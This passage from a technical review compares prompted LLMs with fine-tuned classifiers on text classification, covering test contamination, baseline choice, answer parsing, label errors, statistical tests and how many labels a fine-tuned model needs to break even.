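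The mean score across prompts estimates what a user without labels should expect from a reasonable prompt, while the maximum shows what the model can do once someone has tuned the prompt. A paper can legitimately report either if it makes clear which one it reports, but a table that compares one model's maximum with another's mean is misleading.

Users without labels can still do better than picking a prompt at random. *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (2022) runs many prompts on the same unlabelled texts, combines their answers into provisional labels, and uses those to select a prompt. This should work when most of the prompts are decent, but it will mislead when they share a mistake. Another option is to use the probability a model gives to the label words. Pecher and colleagues found that this correlated with accuracy across prompts at 0.76 for Llama 3.1, but at only 0.34 for an older Llama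 with 13 billion parameters. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities in full.

General advice on prompt writing has little evidence behind it for language-understanding tasks such as those in GLUE. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 150 papers and guides and sorted their advice into 21 properties, from politeness to clear structure. For these tasks, no property had more than three supporting papers, and 14 had none.

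### Are stronger models less sensitive?

Stronger models seem less affected by reasoning style. Across the seven strategies that Guo and colleagues compared, GPT-5.2's average accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 90.4%. Google's small Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 63.1% with direct answers to 43.3% with the tree search.

However, that experiment held the wording fixed, and the ten-prompt test by Pecher and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters, so neither measures how much wording matters to a strong model. A late-2026 study of emotion labelling found a spread of only about one point across its prompts. By contrast, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes tests in which even high-performing open models did substantially worse with the least favourable phrasing of a request. Reasoning can also still lower the scores of recent models. In *SyntaxBench*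 (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters was given one example and scored 0.90 with thinking mode off and 0.82 with it on.

Some sensitivity to the prompt should fade as models improve, because a capable model can work out that "positive" and "Positive." are the same answer, or that it should label a review even when no instruction follows. But the prompt also matters when it gives the model information it lacks. Skura and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 five examples, which helped even that strong model, presumably by showing how the annotators decided borderline cases.

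## Can the test set-up decide the winner?

Besides the prompt, researchers choose the test data, the fine-tuned model to compare against, how to handle unusable answers and when to run a hosted model. These choices can decide which model scores higher when the two are within a few points of each other. Most of them bias the result in a predictable direction, so a reader can often tell which model the set-up favoured.

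### Contamination helps the LLM

LLMs are trained on a large part of the public web, which includes many NLP datasets with their labels. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguished two ways this can distort a test. In test data contamination, the model has trained on the test items and their labels. In task contamination, it has trained on other labelled examples of the task, such as the dataset's training portion. Task contamination doesn't reveal the test answers, but it gives the LLM some of the task-specific training that only the fine-tuned model is supposed to have.

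Kocoń and colleagues rated how likely ChatGPT was to have trained on each of their 25 datasets, from 0 (impossible) to 3 (highly probable), and also asked ChatGPT. By both measures, its losses were smaller on the datasets it had probably seen. The table below gives means calculated from their published losses. It omits ratings 0 and 1 because each applied to only one task.

| Evidence of exposure | Mean loss, all tasks | Mean loss without emotion tasks |
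|---|---|---|
| Rated 3, highly probable | 14.9% (13 tasks) | 11.8% (12 tasks) |
| Rated 2, probable | 38.0% (10 tasks) | 15.0% (5 tasks) |
| ChatGPT answered that it had trained on the dataset | 11.8% (10 tasks) | 11.8% (10 tasks) |
| ChatGPT answered that it had not | 34.6% (15 tasks) | 14.1% (7 tasks) |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the eight emotion tasks, which include ChatGPT's seven largest losses. According to its own output, ChatGPT had not trained on any of the eight. Without them, the difference is two to three points, too small to interpret with so few tasks.

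The ratings are also guesses based on whether a dataset was public, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT's training data. In their introduction, Kocoń and colleagues argue the opposite, that ChatGPT had very likely not trained on most of the datasets, since it did worse than the specialised systems on all of them. That doesn't follow, because a model can train on a dataset and retain little of it.

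ChatGPT's own answers about its training data are even weaker evidence, because a chatbot can't look up what it was trained on and gives a plausible reply instead. ChatGPT answered that it had not trained on WiC, the word-sense task, but Li and Flanigan prompted gpt-3.5-turbo to write out examples of that task.

### Tests on data from before and after the cut-off

A better test compares datasets released before and after a model's training data ends. Li and Flanigan did this for 12 models and 16 classification datasets, which gave 136 model-dataset pairs with an older dataset and 56 with a newer one. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. Models were significantly more likely to beat it on the older datasets. In 51 of the newer pairs, the model also couldn't produce examples of the task, and it beat the baseline by a significant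 margin in only one of those 51.

To check whether the newer datasets were harder, Li and Flanigan looked at the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the same datasets and found no relation to release year (R² = 0.001).

This is good evidence that contamination helped some LLMs of that period, but it doesn't show how much it helped ChatGPT. Most of the open models stayed near the baseline even on old datasets, so their failures on new ones are weak evidence that they had relied on memorized data. The training data of gpt-3.5-turbo ends in 2021, and only four of the datasets are newer than that. One of those four was tested on GPT-3 models before it was published, so OpenAI may have received the data early.

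Similar checks on newer models mostly find no drop in accuracy. In *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), a set of weekly verbal puzzles, accuracy did not differ significantly before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129). In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), GPT-5 extracted information correctly 86.7% of the time from 27 news documents published after its cut-off, compared with 80.0% for the full collection. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on later items and 59.6% on earlier ones.

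Not having seen an item can't raise a model's score, so the later items in the last two tests must have been easier. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* gives this explanation for its own results, since its later documents were mostly uniform articles from major outlets. Easier items could hide a real effect of contamination. The samples are also small, with only three later items for GPT-5.4 in *ORQA*.

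Testing a trained model on the same old and new datasets as the LLMs shows how much the difficulty changed. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) includes this control, although its data are mostly tables rather than texts. The zero-shot LLMs did worse on eight datasets from after the LLMs' training cut-off than on 24 established ones. So did a specialised model given 16 labelled examples, which suggests that the LLMs did worse because the new datasets were harder, rather than because the LLMs had not memorised them. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), LLMs given 100 examples predicted numbers about as well as trained models on six later datasets.

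Contamination did seem to matter in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tested forecasting. The models' ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with their ranking on the 94 questions whose outcomes none of them could have seen. Some of that difference would arise by chance on a smaller set.

The test closest to this subject is on sentiment. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared zero-shot LLMs with Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that classifies a text by which words are typical of each class. On Amazon reviews, a public dataset that LLMs have very likely seen in training, the LLM scored about 98% and Naive Bayes 88.2%. On a sentiment dataset that LLMs were unlikely to have seen, the LLM scored 73.0% and Naive Bayes 81.7%. The LLM's score fell by about 25 points, and Naive Bayes's fell by 6.5.

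Contamination or annotation conventions could explain that reversal. Naive Bayes learned the new dataset's conventions from its training labels, while the LLM had to guess them. Telling the two explanations apart would require a third dataset that uses conventions familiar to the LLM but was not in its training data.

### How much exposure is worth

The size of the effect is easier to measure when the researcher controls the exposure. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) generated 2,048 new database and Python tasks, each with four plausible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model without it could only guess. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, so for every task one copy had seen the fact and the other had not.

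Exposure to the test tasks during training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points, so searching the training data for exact copies of test items would miss some of this exposure.

These gains can't simply be subtracted from a sentiment score, because each private fact appeared many times in the training data, whereas a real test item may appear once among trillions of words. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), small models trained on copies of a mathematics test improved sharply only at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of English and French models whose developers deliberately continued training on benchmark data and found smaller gains than they had expected.

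Contamination can add several points to an LLM's score on a well-known dataset, but the amount for a given commercial model is unknown. It could easily explain a narrow LLM win on Amazon reviews, though it is a poor explanation for a narrow LLM loss.

### The choice of opponent can help either side

Sada and colleagues also fine-tuned two neural models, which shows how much an LLM's result depends on the model it is compared with. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters. The fine-tuned Qwen3 has 8 billion parameters and chooses a label directly instead of writing text. The scores are accuracies.

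| Test | Zero-shot LLM (Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters) | Naive Bayes | Fine-tuned DistilBERT | Fine-tuned Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 2 labels | 97.8% | 88.2% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| News topics, 4 labels | 89.0% | 89.1% | 90.6% | 93.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 labels | 71.8% | 71.2% | 67.2% | 76.3% |

On the newsgroup posts, the LLM beat DistilBERT by 4.6 points but lost to Qwen3 by 4.5, so the winner depends on which of the two a paper includes. Comparing the LLM with a weak model makes it look better than it is, and comparing it with a very strong one can make fine-tuning look better than anything an ordinary user would build.

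In the 2023 evaluations too, the result depended on which fine-tuned model ChatGPT was compared with. ChatGPT roughly tied with BERT on both the GLUE samples and SST-2, but it clearly trailed larger models, RoBERTa-large on the GLUE samples and T5-11B (11 billion parameters) on SST-2. The comparison with T5-11B shows what labelled data can achieve on film reviews, but someone who plans to fine-tune a 110-million-parameter encoder should expect a result closer to the tie.

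Whether the competing model was trained on the dataset's own labels matters even more than its size. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the models in 24 recent papers with Jev, a decision model, which returns a probability for every option on a closed list instead of writing text. Given only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on all 8 test sets where that method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had.

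### Copied scores, fresh runs and lucky runs

A researcher can copy the fine-tuned model's score from an earlier paper or train the model again. Copying tends to favour the fine-tuned model, since authors publish their best system after careful tuning. Quickly retraining it tends to favour the LLM, because the researcher may not repeat that tuning. For example, the Wrocław group's retrained sarcasm model scored far below the published one, which made ChatGPT's loss on that task look small. On average, though, the choice made almost no difference in that study. Outside the emotion tasks, ChatGPT's mean loss was 12.8% against scores marked as copied in the main table and 12.7% against the group's own runs.

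Copying published scores causes other problems too. Šuppa and Kopčan found that for 15 of their 46 test sets, the published score came from different test items than those they could obtain. For a dataset of Indian court judgments, they could not reproduce the original paper's main result from its released predictions, so they compared Jev with another model from the same paper. A copied score also lacks the rival's answer to each item, which rules out the most sensitive statistical tests.

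Retraining the fine-tuned model can change its score by chance, because fine-tuning starts from random weights in the output layer and shuffles the examples. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports five runs of the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large that differed only in this randomness. Their macro-F1 scores ranged from 93.9 to 95.4 on one dataset and from 85.4 to 87.0 on another. Reporting the best of the five runs would raise the encoder's score by about a point through chance alone. The variation can be far larger with small training sets. One encoder that Šuppa and Kopčan trained on 500 labels averaged 30.8, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points between runs.

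### Answers outside the list

A fine-tuned classifier always returns one of its labels, but an LLM that writes text may not. The researcher can drop the unusable answers, count them as wrong or repair them. If an LLM is right on a share a of its usable answers, and a share u of all its answers is unusable, counting those as wrong gives an accuracy of

a × (1 − u)

An LLM that gets 80% of its usable answers right scores 80% if the researcher drops the unusable ones. If 10% of its answers are unusable, as they were for some open LLMs, counting them as wrong lowers the score to 72%. That 8-point difference is as large as many of the gaps between prompted and fine-tuned models.

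Kocoń and colleagues dropped answers that were not on the list of allowed answers and repaired many others by hand, and both choices helped ChatGPT. They dropped few answers, such as 13 of 1,000 on the aggression task, but repaired many more. People had to process 348 of 1,000 answers on unhealthy comments, 247 on SQuAD and 206 on RACE. In the word-sense task, the group settled every doubtful answer in ChatGPT's favour when the word had only one possible meaning.

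Correcting "negaitiv" to "negative" is reasonable when testing whether the model understood the review, but misleading when testing how well it would work in a company's automated pipeline, unless a script can make the same correction. A script that rejects "Negative." because of the full stop penalises the LLM for a problem a programmer could easily fix.

Adding an answer option can also lower accuracy. Ming Liu and colleagues describe a test of ChatGPT on 100 health topics in which its accuracy fell from 80% to 33% when the prompt allowed "Unsure" as well as "Yes" and "No". Presumably it often chose "Unsure", which counted as wrong. A fine-tuned model with only two outputs cannot give that answer.

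Decision models avoid stray answers, but a scoring rule can still give an accurate one a low score. On one set of user requests, Jev's top choice was right 92.6% of the time, yet it scored zero on the original paper's measure, which was the share of requests for which a statistical procedure could narrow the possible intents to one. The procedure fails if the correct intent gets a probability of zero in more than 1% of the cases used to calibrate it. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and the correct intent got zero in 1.8% of those cases.

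### Errors in the test labels

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined are wrong. These errors can favor either the zero-shot or the fine-tuned models, depending on whether they follow a pattern.

Random errors in the test labels make all models look worse and more alike. With two possible labels and an error rate of e, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of e + a(1 − 2e), so the measured gap between two models is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of ten points shrinks to eight.

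Consistent labelling errors favour the fine-tuned model, which can learn them from training labels that contain the same errors. Suppose the annotators always marked sarcastic praise as positive, and it makes up 10% of the test texts. A model that labelled every text correctly would score 90%, and a fine-tuned model that had learned the annotators' error could score higher.

The Wrocław experts' review allows a rough estimate of the labeling errors in one dataset. ChatGPT disagreed with the annotators on 218 of 987 aggression comments, and the experts accepted only ChatGPT's label in 31% of the disagreements they sampled. If that rate holds for all 218, about 68 labels, or 7% of the dataset, are wrong, and correcting them would raise ChatGPT's accuracy from 78% to 85%.

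But this method can only raise the LLM's score. The experts saw only the comments on which ChatGPT and the annotators disagreed, so they could not find any that both had given the same wrong label. A fair check also has to include a random sample of the comments on which they agreed.

In some datasets, one of the models being compared helped produce the labels. One of the test sets that Šuppa and Kopčan used covers computer attack techniques, and experts had labelled it by reviewing the top 20 suggestions of the model that Jev was compared with. A correct technique outside those 20 could not count as correct, which puts every other system at a disadvantage.

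### Hosted models change between runs

Researchers can save a fine-tuned encoder and get the same answers from it years later. The provider of a hosted LLM can replace it at any time, and even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same set of requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed, nearly always where Jev's confidence was low. The effect on a score is smaller, because some changes fix errors and others introduce them. If each change were equally likely to gain or lose a correct answer, the number of correct answers would typically move by about √173, or 13, which is 0.2 percentage points.

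ChatGPT's individual answers can differ between runs even when its overall score is almost the same. When Kocoń and colleagues repeated the SQuAD test after a week, the F1 score hardly changed, but ChatGPT recognised 64 of the 300 unanswerable questions, down from 76.

Replacing a model can change the result much more, and tends to favour the LLM if only the LLM's score is updated. When Qin and colleagues reran ChatGPT on SST-2 in June 2023 but kept the published T5-11B score, the gap shrank from ten points to four. The smaller gap fairly reflects ChatGPT's progress, but the T5-11B score was several years old by then.

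### Is the difference real, and is a tie a tie?

With only 50 test items, each score has a margin of error of about nine points. Small samples don't in principle favour either model, but they make it more likely that one scores higher by chance. Testing both models on the same items helps, because an item that is hard for both then affects both scores.

McNemar's test uses this pairing for accuracy. It ignores the texts on which both models are right or both are wrong. If b is the number that only the first model got right, and c the number that only the second got right, the test statistic is

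(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For macro-F1, researchers can use a paired bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, compute the difference between the two models on it, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Sada and colleagues' result on news topics shows what can go wrong when models are not scored on the same texts. Their table gives Naive Bayes 89.1% and the LLM 89.0%, but Naive Bayes labelled 2,000 texts and the LLM only 500. In a later experiment that combines the two models, apparently on the 500 texts that both had labelled, Naive Bayes scores 85.6% and the LLM 88.8%, a lead of 16 correct answers for the LLM.

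They report p = 0.07 for this comparison and call the models statistically indistinguishable. About 70 disagreements, split 43 to 27, would produce that p-value:

(16 − 1)² / 70 = 3.2

With those numbers, the 95% interval for the LLM's lead runs from −0.1 to 6.5 points. The data are compatible with both no difference and a six-point lead, so a non-significant result on 500 texts is not evidence that the models perform equally well.

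Showing that two models tie requires an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, such as two points. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, which amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For the news topics that interval is 0.5 to 5.9 points, so the test fails and the right conclusion is "undecided".

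Šuppa and Kopčan tested for equivalence with a margin of one point. By raw scores, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. By the statistical tests, it was significantly better on 8, significantly worse on 30, undecided on 8 and equivalent on none. A one-point margin demands a lot of data. Suppose two models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 14% of the texts, as in the news example. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the researcher needs

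(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.14 / 0.01² ≈ 12,000 texts

and all but four of the 46 test sets were smaller than that. A two-point margin needs about 3,000.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Before opening the test set, write down the prompts, the label list, the rule for unusable answers and the equivalence margin. Count any labels used to choose a prompt, and let the fine-tuned model train on the same ones.
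2. Test on data from after the LLM's training cut-off, or on unpublished data, as well as on an established dataset for the same task. Run the fine-tuned model on both, so that a change in difficulty shows up in its score too.
3. Fine-tune an ordinary encoder and the strongest model the budget allows. Train each several times and report the average. Show copied scores separately.
4. Give every model the same test items, at least 1,000 of them and more if the expected gap is small.
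5. Process all answers with one script. Count unusable answers as wrong in the main score, and report how many there were and what the score would be without them.
6. Ask people who don't know where each label came from to review a random sample of the test labels, including texts on which the models and the annotators agree.
7. Record the exact model version and the date, keep the raw answers, and send part of the test set twice to see how many answers change.
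8. Report the difference with a paired interval. Use McNemar's test or a paired bootstrap before claiming a win, and an equivalence test before claiming a tie. With many datasets, correct for the number of tests, since at the 5% level about 2 of 46 would look significant by chance alone.

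## How much labelled data does a fine-tuned model need to win?

A fine-tuned model improves with more labelled data, while a zero-shot model's score stays the same. A learning curve plots the fine-tuned model's score against the number of training labels, and the break-even point is the number of labels at which the curve crosses the zero-shot model's score. In studies from 2024 to 2026, this point ranged from under 50 labels to more than 14,000. Much of the variation comes from the number of classes, the strength of the zero-shot model and the kind of model being fine-tuned.

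### Reading a learning curve

Abdul Rahman Iqbal and two colleagues plotted performance against the amount of labelled training data in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. One of their datasets contains sentences from financial news that annotators labelled positive, negative or neutral for investors. They fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large on subsets of different sizes and compared it with the decision model Jev on the same 970 test sentences.

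| Training labels | DeBERTa's macro-F1 minus Jev's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10.8 | −17.2 to −4.7 |
| 250 | +1.9 | −2.0 to 5.7 |
| 500 | +7.1 | 4.0 to 10.3 |
| 1,000 | +8.3 | 5.1 to 11.5 |
| 2,500 | +10.4 | 7.5 to 13.4 |
| 3,090 (all) | +11.1 | 8.1 to 14.2 |

A straight line between the first two points crosses zero at

100 + 150 × 10.8 / (10.8 + 1.9) = 228 labels

At 250 labels, though, the interval still includes zero, so DeBERTa's small lead could be due to chance. Iqbal and colleagues count DeBERTa as ahead only when the whole interval is above zero, so they place the break-even point between 250 and 500 labels. They trained five models at each training-set size on different random subsets, and the interval accounts for both the variation between those models and chance in the choice of test sentences.

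### What a decision model is

TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026, and several similar products followed within weeks. The user sends Jev a text, a question and a list of options with descriptions. The company has not disclosed how Jev computes its probabilities for the options.

Open decision models such as Tev1 and Nimble, which Together AI and Bespoke Labs fine-tuned from the Qwen3.5 LLMs, take a prompt that gives each option a letter. A program reads the score that the model assigns to each letter as its next token. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities, as in BERT's output layer, but only over the listed letters.

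An ordinary LLM can produce the same kind of output if its developer exposes these scores. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format itself improves the answers. OpenAI's decision service, which ran on the LLM GPT-6 Luna, had a macro-F1 within 0.1 points of GPT-6 Luna answering in text. Strands Decider 2B, an open decision model with 2 billion parameters, beat Qwen3.5-2B, an ordinary LLM from the same base model, by 9.7 points. Reading Qwen's label probabilities instead of its text changed its score by only 0.1 points, so Strands Decider's lead came from its training, which included learning to imitate a model twice its size.

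Decision training can also lower a model's score. Nimble-9B differs from Qwen3.5-9B only in having had that training, yet it scored 12 points lower on the financial news, mainly because it labelled many neutral sentences positive.

Jev is a reasonable stand-in for a good LLM without fine-tuning when finding break-even points. It matched GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning mode off, on the emotion data. Neither study tested the most capable LLMs of late 2026. Those might score higher, and a fine-tuned model would then need more labelled data to match them.

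### Five datasets, five break-even points

Iqbal and colleagues repeated the experiment on four more English datasets. HateXplain contains social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and TREC-6 contains questions labelled by the type of answer they need. HWU64 and CLINC150 contain requests to digital assistants, with 64 and 150 possible intents respectively. They also lightly fine-tuned an LLM, Qwen3.5-4B, with 100, 500 and 2,500 labels.

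| Dataset | Classes | Jev's macro-F1 | Labels DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev | Labels the tuned 4B LLM needed | DeBERTa's final lead, all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 51.4 | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer | 18.9 |
| Financial news | 3 | 75.2 | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer | 11.1 |
| TREC-6 | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 | 4.9 |
| HWU64 | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 | 3.6 |
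| CLINC150 | 150 | 97.8 | Not reached with 14,939 | 500 to 2,500, barely | 0.4 |

On CLINC150, DeBERTa finished 0.4 points ahead of Jev, but the interval for that lead runs from −0.07 to 0.8, so DeBERTa never clearly overtook Jev. The tuned LLM also finished 0.4 points ahead, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.8.

For a given number of labels, a task with more classes has fewer examples of each. A three-class task with 2,500 labels has about 833 examples per class, while CLINC150 has about 17. With 100 labels, 50 of the CLINC150 intents had no training example, and DeBERTa finished 76 points behind Jev. Jev also left less room for improvement on some tasks. It scored 97.8 on CLINC150, so no model could beat it by more than 2.2 points, a lead that is hard to tell from chance.

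Five datasets are too few to separate these effects. Jev scored about the same on TREC-6 and HWU64, but DeBERTa needed fewer labels on TREC-6, which has 6 classes, than on HWU64, which has 64. This may mean that tasks with more classes need more labels, but the two datasets differ in other ways too.

Jev's weakness on hate speech also seems to come from annotation conventions. The annotators applied the hate speech label to 31% of posts, while Jev, Tev1 and Nimble gave it an average probability of 44% to 58%. Their definition was broader than the annotators', and a few hundred labels are enough to teach a model the annotators' definition. Even logistic regression on word counts, a far simpler method, overtook Jev with 500 to 1,000 labels. On the other four datasets, it never clearly overtook Jev, even with all the training data.

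### The right answer was always on a short list

Iqbal and colleagues divided the 150 intents in CLINC150 into eight fixed groups of 18 or 19, and showed each model only the group that contained the right answer. They did the same with HWU64, using three groups of 21 or 22. The other datasets have only three or six classes, so the models saw them all. The break-even points therefore apply to choosing among 3 to 22 options that always include the right answer.

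The group chose fixed lists after finding that an alternative design leaked the answer. In that design, each list held the right answer and the answers closest to it in meaning. A classifier that saw the list but not the request picked the right answer for 97.6% of the CLINC150 examples.

In a real assistant, another program would have to choose the group of intents first. When a word-count classifier did this, it chose wrongly for 6.2% of CLINC150 requests and 7.0% of HWU64 requests, and every system lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy. Choosing among all 150 intents at once is harder for an untrained model, so DeBERTa could break even with fewer labelled examples. But it is harder for DeBERTa too, and the study did not measure the net effect.

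### Labels missing from the count

A model described as fine-tuned on 100 labels has usually used more than that. Researchers choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training by scoring candidate models on a separate labelled set, the development set. For financial news, this set had 775 sentences regardless of the number of training labels, so the "100-label" encoder used 875 labelled sentences.

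Iqbal and colleagues later reran the experiment with a fifth of each label budget set aside for these choices. With 100 labels, DeBERTa's macro-F1 on financial news fell from 64.3 to 51.0. DeBERTa's break-even ranges didn't change on any dataset, probably because losing a fifth of the labels matters less with larger budgets. The tuned LLM lost its narrow lead on CLINC150 and fell 0.2 points behind Jev, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.3.

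The rerun also corrected a flaw in the original training schedule, which made 20 passes through the data for budgets up to 500 labels but only 5 for larger ones. As a result, DeBERTa received fewer weight updates with 1,000 labels than with 500, and it scored slightly lower on CLINC150. In the rerun, its CLINC150 score at 1,000 labels rose from 51.5 to 77.4. Dips like this in a learning curve usually reflect the training recipe more than the value of the extra labels.

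With very few labels, a fine-tuned model's score depends heavily on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), the standard deviation between runs of the same fine-tuning method reached 12 points on some datasets with 64 training labels. If such scores follow a bell curve, about one run in six lands more than 12 points below the average, and a user who trains a single model can't tell whether theirs is one of them without more labelled texts to test it on. The experiment also used about 1,000 development examples for most datasets, far more than the 64 it trained on.

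### Political texts, personal data and one inbox

*Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research* (Wang, Qu and Ye, 2024) compared RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on 200, 500 and 1,000 labels, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows their accuracies, with no examples in GPT-4o's prompt.

| Task | Classes | GPT-4o | RoBERTa, 200 labels | RoBERTa, 500 | RoBERTa, 1,000 |
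|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic news, good or bad | 2 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 73.4 | 73.9 |
| Party manifestos | 8 | 47.8 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| New Zealand parliamentary speeches | 8 | 40.6 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 61.7 |
| COVID-19 policy measures | 20 | 65.8 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| State of the Union speeches | 22 | 50.9 | 47.8 | 56.3 | 57.8 |

RoBERTa was ahead with 200 labels on three tasks, but it needed between 200 and 500 to get ahead on the State of the Union speeches and more than 500 on the COVID-19 measures. Each test set has only 300 to 382 texts, so every score has a margin of error of about five points, and it is unclear whether RoBERTa is better or worse on economic news.

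In Wang and colleagues' table, GPT-4o did best against models fine-tuned on 200 labels on the tasks with 20 and 22 classes, and worst on the two with 8. This does not support their conclusion that GPT models have their clearest advantage when there are few classes, but it agrees with Iqbal's finding that fine-tuned models need more labels to break even when there are more classes. Label names probably matter too. "Curfew" and "Quarantine" give a prompted model nearly all the information it needs to classify a COVID-19 measure, while "Fabric of Society", one of the classes for manifestos and speeches, is much vaguer.

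A few labelled examples can go into the prompt instead of being used for fine-tuning. On the State of the Union speeches, one example per class raised GPT-4o's score from 50.9% to 59.0%, about the same as RoBERTa trained on 1,000 labels. On the tasks with 8 and 20 classes, adding examples changed GPT-4o's score by less than two points.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) compares a ready-made detector of personal information, used without further training, with a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. The encoder overtook the detector at about 500 labelled examples on artificial English texts and about 1,000 on artificial medical texts. In French, German and Spanish it did so with only 100, and in German its F1 with 100 examples was 82.8, against 60.1 for the detector. In these comparisons the encoder only marked text as personal or not. When it also had to identify which of 17 types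 the information was, 100 examples gave it about six per type, too few to learn them.

The smallest break-even point comes from a study of one person's email. *Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) tested two small Tev1 decision models on sorting 135 emails by type. Without training, they got 52.6% and 53.3% right, below the 58.5% from always guessing the most common type. Logistic regression on word and character counts reached 68.1% with 50 labels. People sort their own mail by private rules, so an untrained model has little information about how to sort it. But these two models are a weak test of zero-shot performance. In Lucca's earlier work on the same inbox, the best hosted model was not significantly worse than logistic regression with about 200 labels.

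Lucca then fine-tuned the Tev1 models on the same emails as the logistic regression, after committing to hypotheses and decision rules in writing. With all 587 labels, the larger Tev1 model identified the type of 76.7% of emails correctly and logistic regression 73.3%, a difference of four or five emails. On three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message needs a reply, logistic regression did better at every training-set size. The Tev1 model did better on rare types, with a macro-F1 of 58.1 against 40.6. The training data contained only 7 offers and 8 spam messages, and logistic regression never predicted either type.

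### Fine-tuning the LLM instead

Iqbal and colleagues tuned Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA, a method cheap enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The original weight matrices W stay fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W:

W′ = W + 2BA

If W is a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, it has 4 million weights, while A, with 16 rows, and B, with 16 columns, have 64,000 between them. The "Q" stands for quantised, because the program stores the fixed weights at low precision during training to save memory.

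The tuned LLM needed far fewer labels than DeBERTa on tasks with many classes. With 100 labels on CLINC150, it was 2.6 points behind Jev, while DeBERTa was 76.3 behind. The LLM could already read the names and descriptions of the classes, so it needed labels only to correct its mistakes. DeBERTa's output layer started from random weights and had to learn from examples which class each of its 150 outputs stood for.

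With 2,500 labels, the LLM led Jev by 3.6 points on HWU64 and 0.4 on CLINC150. DeBERTa needed the full training sets of 7,871 and 14,939 labels to reach the same leads. On the three-class hate speech and financial news tasks, the two models were within two points of each other at 2,500 labels, so the LLM had an advantage there only with fewer labels.

Fine-tuning also helped more than switching to a better untuned model of the same size. With 500 labels, the tuned Qwen3.5-4B beat its untuned version by 3 to 22 points across the five datasets, and beat Tev1-4B by 1 to 18. On financial news, part of the gain over the untuned version arose because the prompt format suited the untuned model badly.

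The gap between encoders and fine-tuned LLMs narrows when labels are plentiful. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* includes results for sorting newsgroup posts into 20 types and user requests into 60, with over 11,000 training texts for each task. The table shows accuracies with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Newsgroup posts, untrained | Newsgroup posts, fine-tuned | User requests, untrained | User requests, fine-tuned |
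|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | | 88.1 | | 90.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 52.2 | 91.6 | 61.7 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 69.5 | 91.5 | 78.9 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 80.4 | | 81.9 | |

Before training, the larger Llama was 17 points ahead of the smaller one on both tasks. After training, they were level, and both beat RoBERTa by about 3.5 points on newsgroup posts. Their lead on user requests was under a point, which could be due to chance with 2,974 test texts. Training adjusted every weight in these models, so the experiment would be hard to repeat on a single graphics card.

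The untrained scores are less reliable. With five examples in the prompt, every untrained LLM, including GPT-4, scored exactly 0% on newsgroup posts. A fault in the output format or the scoring must have caused this, and a milder form of the same fault may have lowered the other untrained scores.

### Ten emotion datasets in five languages

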